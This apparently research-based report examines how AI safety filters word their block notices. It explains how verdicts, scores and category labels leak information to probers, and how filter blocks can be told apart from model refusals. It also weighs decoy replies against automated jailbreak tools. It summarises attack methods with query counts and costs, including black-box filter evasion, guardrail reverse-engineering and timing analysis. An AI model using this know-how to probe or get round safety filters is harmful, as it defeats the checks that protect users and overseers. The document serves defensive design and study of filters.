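When a filter blocks an action, coding tools generally let the agent try something else before interrupting the user. Cursor sends its filter's explanation back to the agent, which can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. Cursor says the user is interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats in this mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar process. The agent looks for another approach after a block, and the user gets a permission request if the agent keeps attempting blocked actions. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) sets a fixed limit on retries. Once the agent reaches it, the filter blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full interaction history and all the feedback the agent was given.

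## What does a block notice reveal to someone probing the filter?

A notice that helps an honest sender recover from a block also reaches anyone probing the filter. Designers of login pages, encryption protocols and firewalls had this problem long before AI services did, and some learned from their own failures how much a short error message can reveal.

### Errors in older systems

Some websites return one error for an unknown email address and another for a wrong password. This helps people who have forgotten which address they signed up with. It also lets an outsider test a long list of addresses, find which ones have accounts and guess passwords only for those. The usual fix is to show the same message in both cases, such as "Incorrect email address or password". This fails if the site reveals the same fact elsewhere, for example through a sign-up form that rejects an address as "already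 registered", or a login page that takes longer to respond when the account exists because it has a stored password to check.

In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that error messages could expose encrypted web traffic. Software using RSA encryption added filler in a fixed format, called padding, to a message, and the server checked the format after decrypting it. Some servers returned a distinct error when the format was wrong. Each response revealed only whether the format was correct, but an outsider who had recorded an encrypted message could work out its contents by sending the server roughly a million altered versions and studying the pattern of errors.

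In 2002, Serge Vaudenay described a similar flaw in another common type of encryption. An outsider needed only about 128 attempts, on average, to recover each byte of text. Protocol designers responded by making padding errors look like other errors, but in 2003 Vaudenay and colleagues showed that small differences in response time could still reveal which errors were padding errors.

Hiding padding errors does almost no harm to honest users, because software that works properly rarely causes them. AI filters, however, regularly block legitimate prompts, so honest senders have much more use for an explanation.

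Firewalls offer a choice closer to the one AI services face. A firewall can reject unwanted traffic with an error or drop it without replying. A rejection immediately confirms that there is a machine at that address. Dropping the traffic slows down anyone scanning the network, because each attempt has to time out, but the silence often suggests that a firewall is there. Legitimate software has to wait too, and it may misinterpret the silence. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of security measures, describes a related problem in which the TCP protocol treats data lost to noise on a wireless link as a sign of network congestion and responds incorrectly.

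Control SI-11 in the same catalogue covers error messages in general. These messages should give the information needed to correct a problem "without revealing information that could be exploited", and only people in roles chosen by the organisation should see them. NIST's examples of exploitable information include implementation details, personal data, and business information that a reader could infer from the message.

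SI-11 doesn't settle what to do when the same detail helps both honest users and probers. An honest developer can learn from Anthropic's `reasoning_extraction` category that the answer format caused a block, and so can a prober. Another NIST control calls for organisations to verify that their systems respond to invalid input in a predictable, documented way. That counts against varying the replies at random to confuse probers.

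### What a prober can learn from verdicts alone

The most cautious notice would contain only the verdict, blocked or allowed. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how much an adversary could learn from the verdict alone. Their example was a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a spam filter and observes which ones the filter blocks. The spammer needs only one message that gets through and still makes nearly the same sales pitch, and can find it without understanding the whole filter.

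"Adversarial Learning" (2005) analyses linear classifiers, a simple type of filter that was then very common. These filters add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total is above a threshold. The paper proves that an adversary can find a good disguise with a manageable number of tests (one that grows polynomially with the number of words). If adding or removing any word is equally undesirable to the spammer, the disguise needs at most twice as many changes as the best possible one. Evading a filter can be much easier than understanding it, since the paper also proves that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which computer scientists generally take to mean impractical for large cases.

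Lowd and Meek simulated a spammer attacking two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000, when the spammer could choose from only 1,000 words, to 261,000, with a dictionary of 23,000. More than half the time, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum possible. The spammer could not begin the attack in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

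These numbers don't carry over to a filter that is itself a language model, because a prompt's meaning depends on much more than the words it contains. But the method needed only the filter's verdicts. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a broader family of filters, and again the adversary did not need to map the boundary between blocked and allowed messages.

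### Measuring the leak

Information theory gives a way to compare different notices. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A verdict can't carry more than that. It carries less when one answer is far more likely than the other, because the likely answer is hardly news. If a filter blocks a share *p* of prompts, the average information in a verdict is

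−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

When the filter blocks 1% of prompts, this comes to about 0.08 bits.

Naming the category of a block raises the maximum amount of information a reply can reveal. If Anthropic's filters either allow a request to Claude, block it under one of the five named categories, or block it without naming one, there are seven possible outcomes, so the reply can reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. The table gives the maximum for other kinds of reply.

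| Reply | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or allowed | 2 | 1 bit |
| Claude's seven outcomes | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1, one decimal place | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1, two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Azure's ratings of four harms at four levels each | 256 | 8 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1, eight decimal places | About 100 million | 26.6 bits |

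Actual replies carry much less than 2.8 bits, because reaching that figure would require Anthropic's filters to block six of every seven requests. If they blocked 1% of requests, and the six block categories were equally common, a reply would carry about 0.11 bits on average. Less than 0.03 bits of that would come from naming the category.

Probers, though, choose prompts that the filter might either block or allow, rather than sending ordinary traffic. If the filter blocked half of these prompts and the six kinds of block were equally common, each reply would carry about 2.3 bits of information. But someone who keeps asking about malware can usually guess that any block will be labeled `cyber`. If that guess is right 95% of the time and the other five kinds of block share the remaining 5%, the reply carries about 1.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for the block-or-allow verdict alone. Hiding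 the category would deprive this prober of only about a sixth of the information.

Small leaks add up over many attempts. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities takes about 10 bits, which means at least ten verdicts if each carries a full bit, and more than 120 if each carries 0.08 bits. Vaudenay's attack decrypted text with 128 attempts per eight-bit byte, or about 0.06 bits per attempt.

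In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) found that when attacks on seven language models adapted to the replies, doubling the useful information in each reply roughly halved the number of queries needed. They measured the information in the models' answers, written reasoning and word probabilities, so the exact relationship may not hold for block notices.

Bits measure how surprising a reply is, not how useful it is to the prober. A prober whose malware request came back labeled `reasoning_extraction` might learn a lot from that one unexpected label, since it would suggest that the request's format had caused the block. Resending a prompt to a filter that always gives it the same verdict reveals nothing new.

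### Why a score reveals more than a verdict

Suppose a filter blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or above, and a prober sends two versions of the same request. The first scores 0.97 and the second 0.81. Both are blocked, but if the block notices include the scores, the prober can see that the change brought the request closer to passing. Without the scores, the prober couldn't tell whether the change had helped, hurt or made no difference.

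When a block notice includes the filter's score, a prober can learn from almost every attempt how a change to the prompt affected the score. A prober who sees only verdicts can't tell that a change mattered until the outcome flips, which may not happen for thousands of attempts. If the service also returns scores for prompts it allows, the prober can easily find the threshold, because it lies between the highest score that passed and the lowest that was blocked.

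In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured the difference on commercial prediction services of the time. They studied copying models rather than evading filters, but pointed out that someone who has copied a spam or fraud detector can often avoid it too. Many services returned a confidence score with each prediction. For the simplest models, each score gives one equation in the model's unknown weights, so a prober needs only as many replies as there are unknowns. The researchers set up a model for recognising handwritten digits on Amazon's service and copied it with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

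Copying a model from its predicted labels alone took about 50 times as many queries as copying it with scores for simple two-way classifiers, and about 100 times as many for models with more classes. For small neural networks, an average of 108,200 label-only queries produced copies that agreed with the originals on about 99% of test inputs. Today's filters are much larger, and nobody could solve one as a set of equations, so the factors of 50 and 100 are only a rough guide. But they suggest that removing a score from a block notice hinders a prober far more than removing a category.

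Tramèr and colleagues also discussed rounding as a defence. Rounding to one decimal place would turn 0.97 and 0.81 into 1.0 and 0.8, so the prober would still see the improvement, but it would hide smaller steps, such as the one from 0.97 to 0.96. The eight decimal places in Google Cloud's sample response would reveal even tiny changes.

An honest sender has little use for a score. Knowing that a supplier's quotation scored 0.81 wouldn't help the purchasing employee much, and administrators can read scores in a log, as they can with Databricks.

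### What a reason reveals

A stated reason can show a prober what a filter covers and how strict its settings are. The notices that AI services return today can reveal several kinds of detail:

- **The subjects it checks.** A category name confirms that the filter looks for a particular kind of content. Anthropic publishes its categories, so its notices reveal only how the filter classified this request. A company's own rules are more sensitive. Because Databricks' errors name the guardrail, one named after an unannounced merger would give away the merger.
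- **The stage of the block.** AWS's separate message for a blocked answer shows that the prompt got past the input filter and that the model was willing to respond.
- **The part at fault.** A prober who supplied both a prompt and a document learns from TrueFoundry's message which one to change.
- **Partial progress.** If Model Armor's list of violated filters shrinks from three to two after a revision, the prober can see an improvement even though Google has blocked both versions. The list then works like a crude score.
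- **The threshold.** Azure can rate both allowed and blocked content. If text rated "low" for violence gets through and text rated "medium" doesn't, the prober has found the customer's setting.
- **Whether the filter ran.** From Azure's warning that its filter didn't run, a prober can see that prompts are going through unchecked.

A block notice reveals less when its reason is ambiguous. OpenAI's `cyber_policy` error leaves most probers unsure whether their latest prompt contributed to the block, but it also leaves honest developers unsure.

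Someone probing the manufacturer's assistant through its chat page would see only what the developer passes on, which fits SI-11's limit on who sees error messages. But many providers sell API access widely, and a prober with a developer account can study the provider's standard filter directly. Hiding details from end users therefore protects a company's own rules and thresholds more than it protects a filter that anyone can buy.

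The supplier who hid instructions in the quotation never sees the notice. A specific reason would help the supplier only if the purchasing employee passed it on, perhaps by writing back to ask why the file contained hidden instructions, so the case for a vague notice is much weaker than when the sender wrote the blocked text.

### How much protection comes from hiding the details

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports an attack that defeated two leading filters by learning only whether each prompt was blocked, which is one bit per query. The attack took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The accounts used were exempt from bans.

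Each query cost well under a tenth of a cent, so price alone would not deter a determined attacker. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle. A person sending one prompt a minute, day and night, would need about 15 months to send 660,000. A program could send them much faster, but on an ordinary account the repeated flags would probably lead to a ban. Developing the attack also took AISI months.

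AISI notes that most earlier automated attacks depended on more detailed feedback, such as confidence scores or written explanations. Returning only a verdict blocks those methods, which protects against less capable attackers but doesn't stop everyone.

Hiding the reasons for a block doesn't keep a filter's policy secret. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used replies from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 to build copies that approximated their policies, for less than $85 in API fees. The copies had a rule-matching rate above 0.92. That rate comes from multiple-choice questions about values, so it shows that the copies made similar judgements, not that the researchers recovered the wording of any rule.

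However brief the block notice is, anyone who gets a useful answer knows that the filter let the request through. To hide that, the operator would have to withhold or spoil answers to legitimate requests as well, and honest users would soon stop using the service. Even without a notice, senders can often recognise a block from the missing or altered answer.

An operator can still make probing slower and harder by removing details from the notice. Scores help a prober most and an honest sender least, so they are the easiest to leave out. A broad category often tells a prober little new, but it may be all a developer needs to fix a false positive.

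## Does a generic or silent refusal hide the filter?

An operator can remove details from a block notice, or go further and word the notice like a refusal from the model, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that".

Hiding the filter could slow a prober down considerably. Hackett and Garraghan point out in *Behind the Refusal* (2026) that bypassing a filter can take quite different techniques from bypassing a model's safety training. Someone who misjudges the cause of a refusal may waste many attempts changing the wrong thing, and the extra flagged prompts make a ban more likely. Many automated attacks also cannot choose the next prompt without information on whether the filter blocked the last one.

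A generic or silent refusal hides the filter best when the model itself refuses about as often as the filter blocks. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the filters accounted for 675 of the 690 prompts that got no answer, so someone probing the system who always assumed the filter was responsible would have been right 98% of the time.

### Telling blocks from refusals

Hackett and Garraghan tested whether someone who sees only a system's replies can detect a filter behind them. Most of the detail here comes from *Behind the Refusal* (2026), an article by Mindgard, the AI security company that carried out the study with Lancaster University. The researchers combined nine filters, six ways of responding to a blocked prompt and three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) into 162 configurations. They sent each configuration 40 prompts, some harmless and some malicious,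 and compared the replies statistically.

The method detected a filter in all 162 configurations and raised no false alarm on the control, which had no filter. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than the 162 detections, because with only three models there were presumably few unprotected systems to test. The method also identified roughly which kinds of content each filter was meant to block, broadly matching the vendors' descriptions.

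Knowing that a filter exists doesn't show whether it caused a particular refusal. On that harder question, the method achieved an average F1 score of 98% on 100 new prompts. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of refusals labelled as blocks that really were blocks, and recall is the share of real blocks that the method found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

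F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If half of all refusals came from the filter, a method that labelled every refusal as a block would have 100% recall but only 50% precision, giving an F1 of 67%. A method that labelled 100 refusals as blocks, got 98 right and missed two other blocks would have an F1 of 98%.

For five of the nine filters, the method separated blocks from model refusals perfectly. If the average gives each filter equal weight, it scored roughly 95% on the other four. A generic refusal therefore did little to hide the filter's verdict from the prober, and the verdict alone was enough for AISI's attack.

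### The signals that revealed a block

When a block changed the structure of the reply, the change was a reliable sign of a filter. The reply might have a different status code, an extra header or a different set of fields. A detector that used only these signals found 67% of the filters, which would be consistent with four of the six blocking styles changing the reply's structure.

Wording was a similarly reliable sign of a filter. Some blocks stated openly that a filter had acted. Others used an ordinary refusal but repeated it word for word, whereas a model usually varies its refusals to suit the request. A refusal that looks natural by itself can therefore expose the filter, but only when someone compares several replies. The researchers had a language model judge from the replies whether a filter was present. It found 86% of the filters but also wrongly reported a filter in 33% of the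 unprotected controls.

Timing was the weakest of the signals. A block often comes back sooner because the main model never runs. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a set-up in which the input and output filters are calls to a language model. A blocked prompt takes one call, while a prompt that passes takes three, one after another, even if the main model then refuses. Uber's filter is faster still, making 90% of its decisions in under a tenth of a second in load tests by Pal and colleagues. But a quick reply doesn't prove that a filter acted, because an unprotected model may also write less when it receives a malicious prompt. Mindgard found that this caused false alarms.

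Timing can reveal more in other kinds of system. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, in *Exposing the Guardrails*, used differences in response time to work out how OpenAI had arranged a series of filters around its DALL·E image generators.

An empty response doesn't hide the filter any better, because a model that declines a request normally writes at least a sentence. In some of the tests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave empty responses to 82–93% of the prompts, whichever defence the researchers had added. They concluded that Anthropic's own filter caused this and excluded those results from part of their analysis.

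### What a uniform refusal would require

Even on a login page, showing the same error message for every failed login is not enough to make the replies identical. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit organisation for software security, warns that the HTTP status code can still differ, for example 200 in one case and 403 in another. Response times can differ too, so the guide recommends that the server do the same work whether or not the account exists.

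An AI service would have to match its blocks to its model's refusals in four respects.

| Feature | What has to match | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The same code for blocks and model refusals | Operators can't count blocks by looking at error codes |
| Structure | The same fields and headers, with no label for a block | Applications can't tell when to repair the history or use a fallback |
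| Wording | Refusals that vary in the same way | An extra model call for each block, or the loss of the model's own explanations |
| Delay | The same range of response times | Slower replies or wasted computing |

The first two are technically easy because the operator only has to leave information out. But a prober with a developer account will still see the large providers' block labels, even if an application hides them from its own users.

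Matching the wording is harder. One approach, which Slack uses in most cases, is to have a model write a refusal for each block. The refusals then vary naturally, but each one needs another model call. Showing that model the blocked text exposes it to any hidden instructions, while withholding the text may make the refusal noticeably vague.

The other approach is to replace the model's own refusals with the filter's preset sentence. To do this, the service has to recognise refusals in ordinary text, which software does poorly. Replacing them also discards anything useful the model wrote, such as a safer alternative to the request.

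The operator could match the delay by running the main model even after a block and discarding the result, much as OWASP recommends for passwords. In the three-call set-up described above, each blocked prompt would then take three calls instead of one. If the filter blocks 1% of prompts, the total would rise from 298 to 300 calls per 100 prompts, which is affordable, but someone flooding the service with malicious prompts could raise the cost much further. The operator would also have to prevent the discarded run from using tools, and cut it short when the model starts a long answer, because a brief refusal after a long wait would look suspicious.

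Holding replies back for a fixed time avoids the extra calls but slows down honest users. *Isonomy* (2026) measured the slowdown for a related problem. AI services save work by reusing calculations from earlier prompts, and a faster reply can reveal that someone has already sent the same text. Giving every request the same delay added 1.95 seconds. Adjusting the delay to how busy the system was reduced this to 0.83 seconds, and predicting how long each request would have taken without reuse reduced it to 0.17 seconds. Even then, 5–9% of the requests that reused calculations missed their target time. A filter's delays would differ, but an operator would face a similar choice between a simple rule that slows everyone down and a complicated one that needs good predictions.

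Random delays slow responses less, but they also give less protection. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) explains that a prober can repeat a request and average the times, so the delays reduce the leak without eliminating it. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested similar measures against an attack that guesses the topic of an encrypted chat from the size and timing of its data packets. For one model that was especially hard to protect, adding random text or dummy packets reduced the attack's score from about 98% to 93%, where 100% is perfect. The researchers preferred dummy packets to constant timing because the latter would deliver the text more slowly.

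Operators can control timing leaks by delaying a system's outputs. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) showed in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* that this can keep the leak below any limit the operator chooses, though a stricter limit makes the system slower.

A uniform refusal also confuses honest users. OWASP acknowledges that people may give up on an application after several generic errors, and suggests weighing this against how critical the application is. Generic errors work better on login pages, because a user who sees "Invalid user ID or password" knows to retype both, even without learning which was wrong. But "I can't help with that" would probably lead the purchasing employee to reword a harmless question when the supplier's file had caused the block.

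A service that met all four requirements would probably be much harder to read than the systems Hackett and Garraghan tested. But its filter would still block some prompts and allow others, and that pattern can be distinctive. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues describe a way to identify which filter an AI agent uses, even when the model behind it also refuses harmful requests. The prober would also know that a request had failed, unless the operator pretended it had succeeded.

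### What the operator loses

If nobody can tell blocks from refusals, the operator can't tell whether the filter is working. *0%, 45%, or 99%*, from August 2026, shows how misleading the total number of refusals can be. The researchers placed one text-only filter, WildGuard, in front of two models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They varied what the filter had to read and used 100 harmful prompts for each combination.

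In the first setting, the harmful request was in an image and the filter received only a harmless placeholder sentence. In the second, the request was disguised in the text, which the filter received exactly as an attacker would send it. In the third, the researchers gave the filter the undisguised request. No real operator has that text, but some filter evaluations supply it.

| What the filter read | Blocks by the filter, per 100 prompts | Refusals by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
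|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The filter's share is its blocks divided by all refusals, so it doesn't measure how much harm the filter prevented. A system whose filter contributes nothing may still be safe if its model refuses reliably. Someone who saw only the replies would credit the filter for the model's refusals.

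The same study tested InternVL3-8B on 100 harmful requests in images, behind two different filters. With a filter that could read images, all 100 requests were refused, 99 of them by the filter. With a filter that could read only text, 91 were refused, none by the filter.

The mistake becomes harmful when the operator changes models. With InternVL3-8B, requests in images succeeded 8% of the time without a filter and 7% with WildGuard. With Pixtral-12B, which refuses far less often, they succeeded 60% of the time without a filter and 59% with WildGuard. A company that switched from the first model to the second would lose most of its protection even though its filter hadn't changed.

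The researchers could tell the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals because the filter always replaced the model's answer with the same sentence. They counted exact matches as blocks and used a language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. They didn't count similar sentences as blocks, because that would have included some of the model's refusals. This method would not work if the filter and the model refused in the same words.

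Operators can avoid this problem by recording the filter's decisions separately from the replies. Uber's filter records its decision and the final outcome for every interaction, so engineers can tell blocks from model refusals whatever the sender sees. Pal and colleagues caution that a block rate isn't an error rate, which can only be measured with examples that someone has checked.

Customers and outside auditors usually cannot see such records. To find out whether a filter is working behind a generic refusal, they would have to probe the service much as an attacker would, and their answer would be less exact than the operator's count.

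## Would a misleading reply protect better than a plain block?

A refusal shows the sender that the request failed, however it is worded. A decoy reply hides the failure by giving a harmless answer that looks like a success. In tests, decoys have protected models against automated attack tools better than plain blocks have. This advantage depends on attackers being unable to check the reply easily, and honest senders often can't check it either.

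### Why decoys work on automated attackers

*Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) makes the most detailed case for decoys. Soosahabi and Namsani, who work at the electronic test equipment maker Keysight, analyse attack tools that run largely by themselves. One language model writes prompts for the target, and a second model, the *judge*, scores how harmful each answer is. The tool uses the scores to write better prompts. At the end of each cycle, a person may check a few of the highest-scoring answers by hand, since checking all of them would take too long.

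The judge is the tool's weak point. Refusals are so predictable that a judge rarely mistakes one for a success, and each refusal steers the tool away from prompts that don't work. Judges find it much harder to tell whether a cooperative answer contains anything usable. They weigh tone and structure heavily, so a helpful-sounding answer with no useful content can get a high score.

Keysight's decoys have three parts: a cooperative opening, a passage of about 200 words that a model builds from the shuffled words of the request, and a follow-up question. Adding the question noticeably raised the scores. Soosahabi and Namsani also tried telling a model to write misleading answers. They used a model with its refusals suppressed, because ordinary models often decline such requests, but it sometimes wrote genuinely harmful text. A badly designed decoy can therefore cause harm that a block would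 have prevented.

### The odds under each defence

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *b* is the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful answers that it lets through.
- *a* is the judge's miss rate, the share of truly harmful answers that it fails to recognise.
- *g* is the share of decoys that the judge mistakes for successes.
- *N* is the number of attempts in a cycle.
- *K* is the number of answers that the attacker checks by hand in a cycle.

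Soosahabi and Namsani take the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would produce a harmful answer if the filter didn't intervene. Under blocking, an attempt succeeds when the filter misses the answer and the judge recognises it, which has a probability of *b*(1 − *a*). The attacker's chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *b*(1 − *a*))ᴺ.

Suppose the filter misses 5% of harmful answers and the judge misses 10%. Each attempt then has a 4.5% chance of success, and a cycle of 100 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success. One manual check is enough, because the judge rejects every refusal, so anything it selects is a real harmful answer.

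With decoys, the judge still finds a real success in 4.5% of attempts, but it also selects many decoys. The filter replaces a share 1 − *b* of the answers, and the judge accepts a share *g* of the replacements. If *g* is 0.8, this happens in 76% of attempts, so only about one in 18 of the selected answers is real. The chance that any selected answer is a decoy is *g*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *a*) + *g*(1 − *b*)), and the chance that all *K* checked answers are decoys is that fraction to the power *K*. Rearranging gives a limit on the attacker's chance of success in one cycle, however many attempts the tool makes:

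1 − (1 + *b*(1 − *a*) / (*g*(1 − *b*)))⁻ᴷ.

With these figures, the limit is about 5.6% for one manual check and 25% for five.

In this calculation, decoys don't stop any additional harmful answers. About five in 100 still get past the filter, and the judge still recognises four or five of them, but they are mixed in with 76 decoys. An attacker willing to check 80 answers would be back to a 99% chance of success, and at five minutes each, the checks would take less than seven hours. The limit also applies only to a single cycle, so ten independent cycles with one check each would give the attacker a 44% chance of success.

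### Where the calculation breaks down

The formulas assume that the filter and the judge make mistakes independently, but in practice both may miss the same answers. Soosahabi and Namsani's simulations show how much this can matter. They estimated error rates for six judges on 500 harmful requests, and used five of the same models as filters. With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, the attacker's estimated chance of success under blocking was between 94.7% and 99.9% with five of the judges. It was 0.1% when Llama Guard 3 was also the judge, because it missed the same answers in both roles. Using its average miss rate of 6.9% for both roles in the formula would have given 99.9%. The researchers avoided this error by calculating the odds for each request separately. With decoys and one manual check, no combination of filter and judge gave the attacker more than a 16.5% chance.

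The formula for blocking also treats attempts as independent. The broader conclusion, that repeated attempts will eventually succeed, holds as long as the search keeps some minimum chance of finding a success.

Judges don't always recognise refusals, either. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers. One, OpenAI's moderation tool, flagged 34 answers from a Llama 3 model that a human reviewer considered harmless, and 32 of those appear to have been refusals. Wan and colleagues also noticed that a human reviewer may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar subject as plausible, which would make decoys more effective than the formula suggests.

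The calculation doesn't apply when the attacker can easily check directly whether the attack worked. Someone who asks for a password can try the one they get. If the hidden instructions in the supplier's quotation told the assistant to email a price list to the supplier, the supplier would only have to check its inbox. Soosahabi and Namsani argue that many attacks on agents are harder to verify than this, but their experiments covered only requests for harmful text.

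### Tests against real attack tools

Soosahabi and Namsani then ran three published attack tools, GPTFuzz, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, against Vicuna-13B and a Llama 3 model with its refusals suppressed. They gave each tool the same 50 harmful goals for each target and used Llama Guard 3 as the filter. They counted a success only after confirming that the answer was harmful and usable.

| Tool | Target | Confirmed successes with blocking | Confirmed successes with decoys | Successes the tool reported with decoys |
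|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 10 | 0 | 48 |
| GPTFuzz | Modified Llama 3 | 10 | 1 | 48 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| PAIR | Modified Llama 3 | 5 | 0 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Modified Llama 3 | 8 | 0 | 26 |

The tools succeeded in 41 of 300 runs with blocking and in 1 of 300 with decoys. They reported 217 successes with decoys, but 207 of those were decoys that the judge had accepted.

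Much of this benefit came from tools that stop at the first apparent success. GPTFuzz made 34 to 38 attempts per goal on average with blocking, but only six or seven with decoys. An attacker could let the tool continue. Against Vicuna, AutoDAN-Turbo usually ran close to its limit even with decoys, and the decoys eliminated only three successes.

The tests also used old tools and models. PAIR, GPTFuzz and Vicuna date from 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the prompts for GPTFuzz. The tests show that decoys can mislead an automated judge, but they are weak evidence of how well decoys would work against an attacker using today's best models.

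### Other ways to build a decoy

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, which also tries to make an attack tool stop early. ProAct activates when the target model refuses a request or a separate filter detects an attack. A second model then writes a decoy from a short summary of the topic, without seeing the request itself, which lowers the risk that it will write something harmful. It revises the decoy until a stand-in judge rates it convincing or the attempts run out. Some decoys are strings of symbols with an emphatic note that they contain encoded instructions.

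Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models and four sets of harmful requests. With ProAct in place, PAIR's success rate was 4% or less in every test. ProAct did much worse against X-Teaming, a newer tool that spreads an attack over a conversation and succeeded in 3% to 80% of cases. Decoys worked better alongside a good filter. On GPT-4.1 mini, X-Teaming succeeded in 8–26% of cases with an output filter alone, and adding ProAct cut this to 0–2%.

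*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) describes a system that uses decoys to find out what the sender wants. The system removes usable detail from risky answers and adds a "bait" question that invites the sender to reveal more. An honest sender might find the question useful, or at least harmless. Wu and colleagues report a defence rate of 98%, against 20% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. However, every test conversation was an attack, so a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. They call the paper a very simple preprint and promise larger tests.

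*HoneyTrap* takes the opposite approach to ProAct by trying to keep the attacker busy. One component delays suspicious requests and answers vaguely, a second writes decoys that become more elaborate as the conversation goes on, a third records the attacker's methods, and a fourth coordinates the other three. In 100 staged attacks of three to ten turns, attackers succeeded 6–14% of the time, depending on the target model. Against the best of four other defences, they succeeded 11–26% of the time. The targets were older models such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

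HoneyTrap's lead author and colleagues later tested a similar system of decoys on newer models. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time on GPT-5, 2.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.0% on DeepSeek-V3. With the best alternative defense on each model, the rates were 3.0%, 2.8% and 6.8%. Those alternatives were written instructions that put safety first or reminded the model to behave responsibly, and they deceived almost nobody. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the decoy system was barely safer than a few extra sentences in the prompt.

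### Can attackers learn to recognise decoys?

An attacker who knows about decoys can use a stricter judge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that researchers should test any defence against attackers who adapt to its design, and Soosahabi and Namsani ran two such tests.

In the first, they combined six judges and varied how many had to agree and how high their scores had to be. The strictest rule reduced the share of decoys accepted from 71% to 8%, but increased the share of real successes missed from 3% to 18%. With a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers, the strictest rule raised the limit on the attacker's success from 6.7% to 35% for one manual check, and from 29% to 88% for five. The researchers call this a trade-off, but most attackers would accept it. A filter that misses only 1% of harmful answers lowers the limits under the strictest rule to 9.4% for one check and 39%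 for five.

In the second test, PAIR's judge was explicitly warned about cooperative answers with no usable content, and an apparently successful prompt had to work in two of three repeats to count as confirmed. PAIR had two confirmed successes in 50 runs with decoys, compared with five with blocking. These numbers are too small to show a reliable difference. Even with the warning, 35 of the 37 successes PAIR reported were decoys.

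Soosahabi and Namsani reply that stricter judging and more manual checks take away the speed that makes automated attacks attractive. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who targets many services with little effort, but weaker for one with a single valuable target. They didn't test a judge trained on examples of their decoys, which all follow the same three-part pattern.

### Who pays for the decoys

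Decoys take more computation than blocks. ProAct generates about 814 extra tokens (short pieces of text) for each malicious prompt, compared with two for a simple input filter. HoneyTrap cuts the number of requests a system can handle by about 20%. Attackers also have to use more resources, at least when the decoys keep them talking. When decoys make an attack tool stop early, the service may save money because it has fewer prompts to process. For an ordinary prompt, ProAct adds only about 374 input tokens and three output tokens, so the extra computation alone is unlikely to rule decoys out.

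A much stronger objection is that decoys make each false positive more harmful to honest senders. Soosahabi and Namsani point out that decoys don't increase the number of false positives, since they follow the same filter decisions as blocks. But suppose a parent asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the filter mistakes this for a request to make poison gas. After a refusal, the parent can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, whereas a decoy gives them a friendly answer that is useless by design and no reason to suspect it.

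None of the five studies measured how honest people react to a decoy.

| Study | What it measured for honest senders | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Soosahabi and Namsani | Nothing | Any test with honest users |
| Zhao and colleagues | No change in scores on ordinary instructions | Legitimate requests that the model wrongly refuses |
| Wu and colleagues | Nothing | Any harmless conversations |
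| *HoneyTrap* | Average quality ratings of 7.1 to 8.4 in harmless conversations | Ratings for the same models without the defence |
| Li and colleagues | Average ratings fell from 8.3–9.3 to 7.7–7.8, and the system mistook 9% of harmless requests for attacks | What the senders of those requests received |

If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the error rate were 9%, about 99 of every 100 prompts treated as attacks would come from honest senders.

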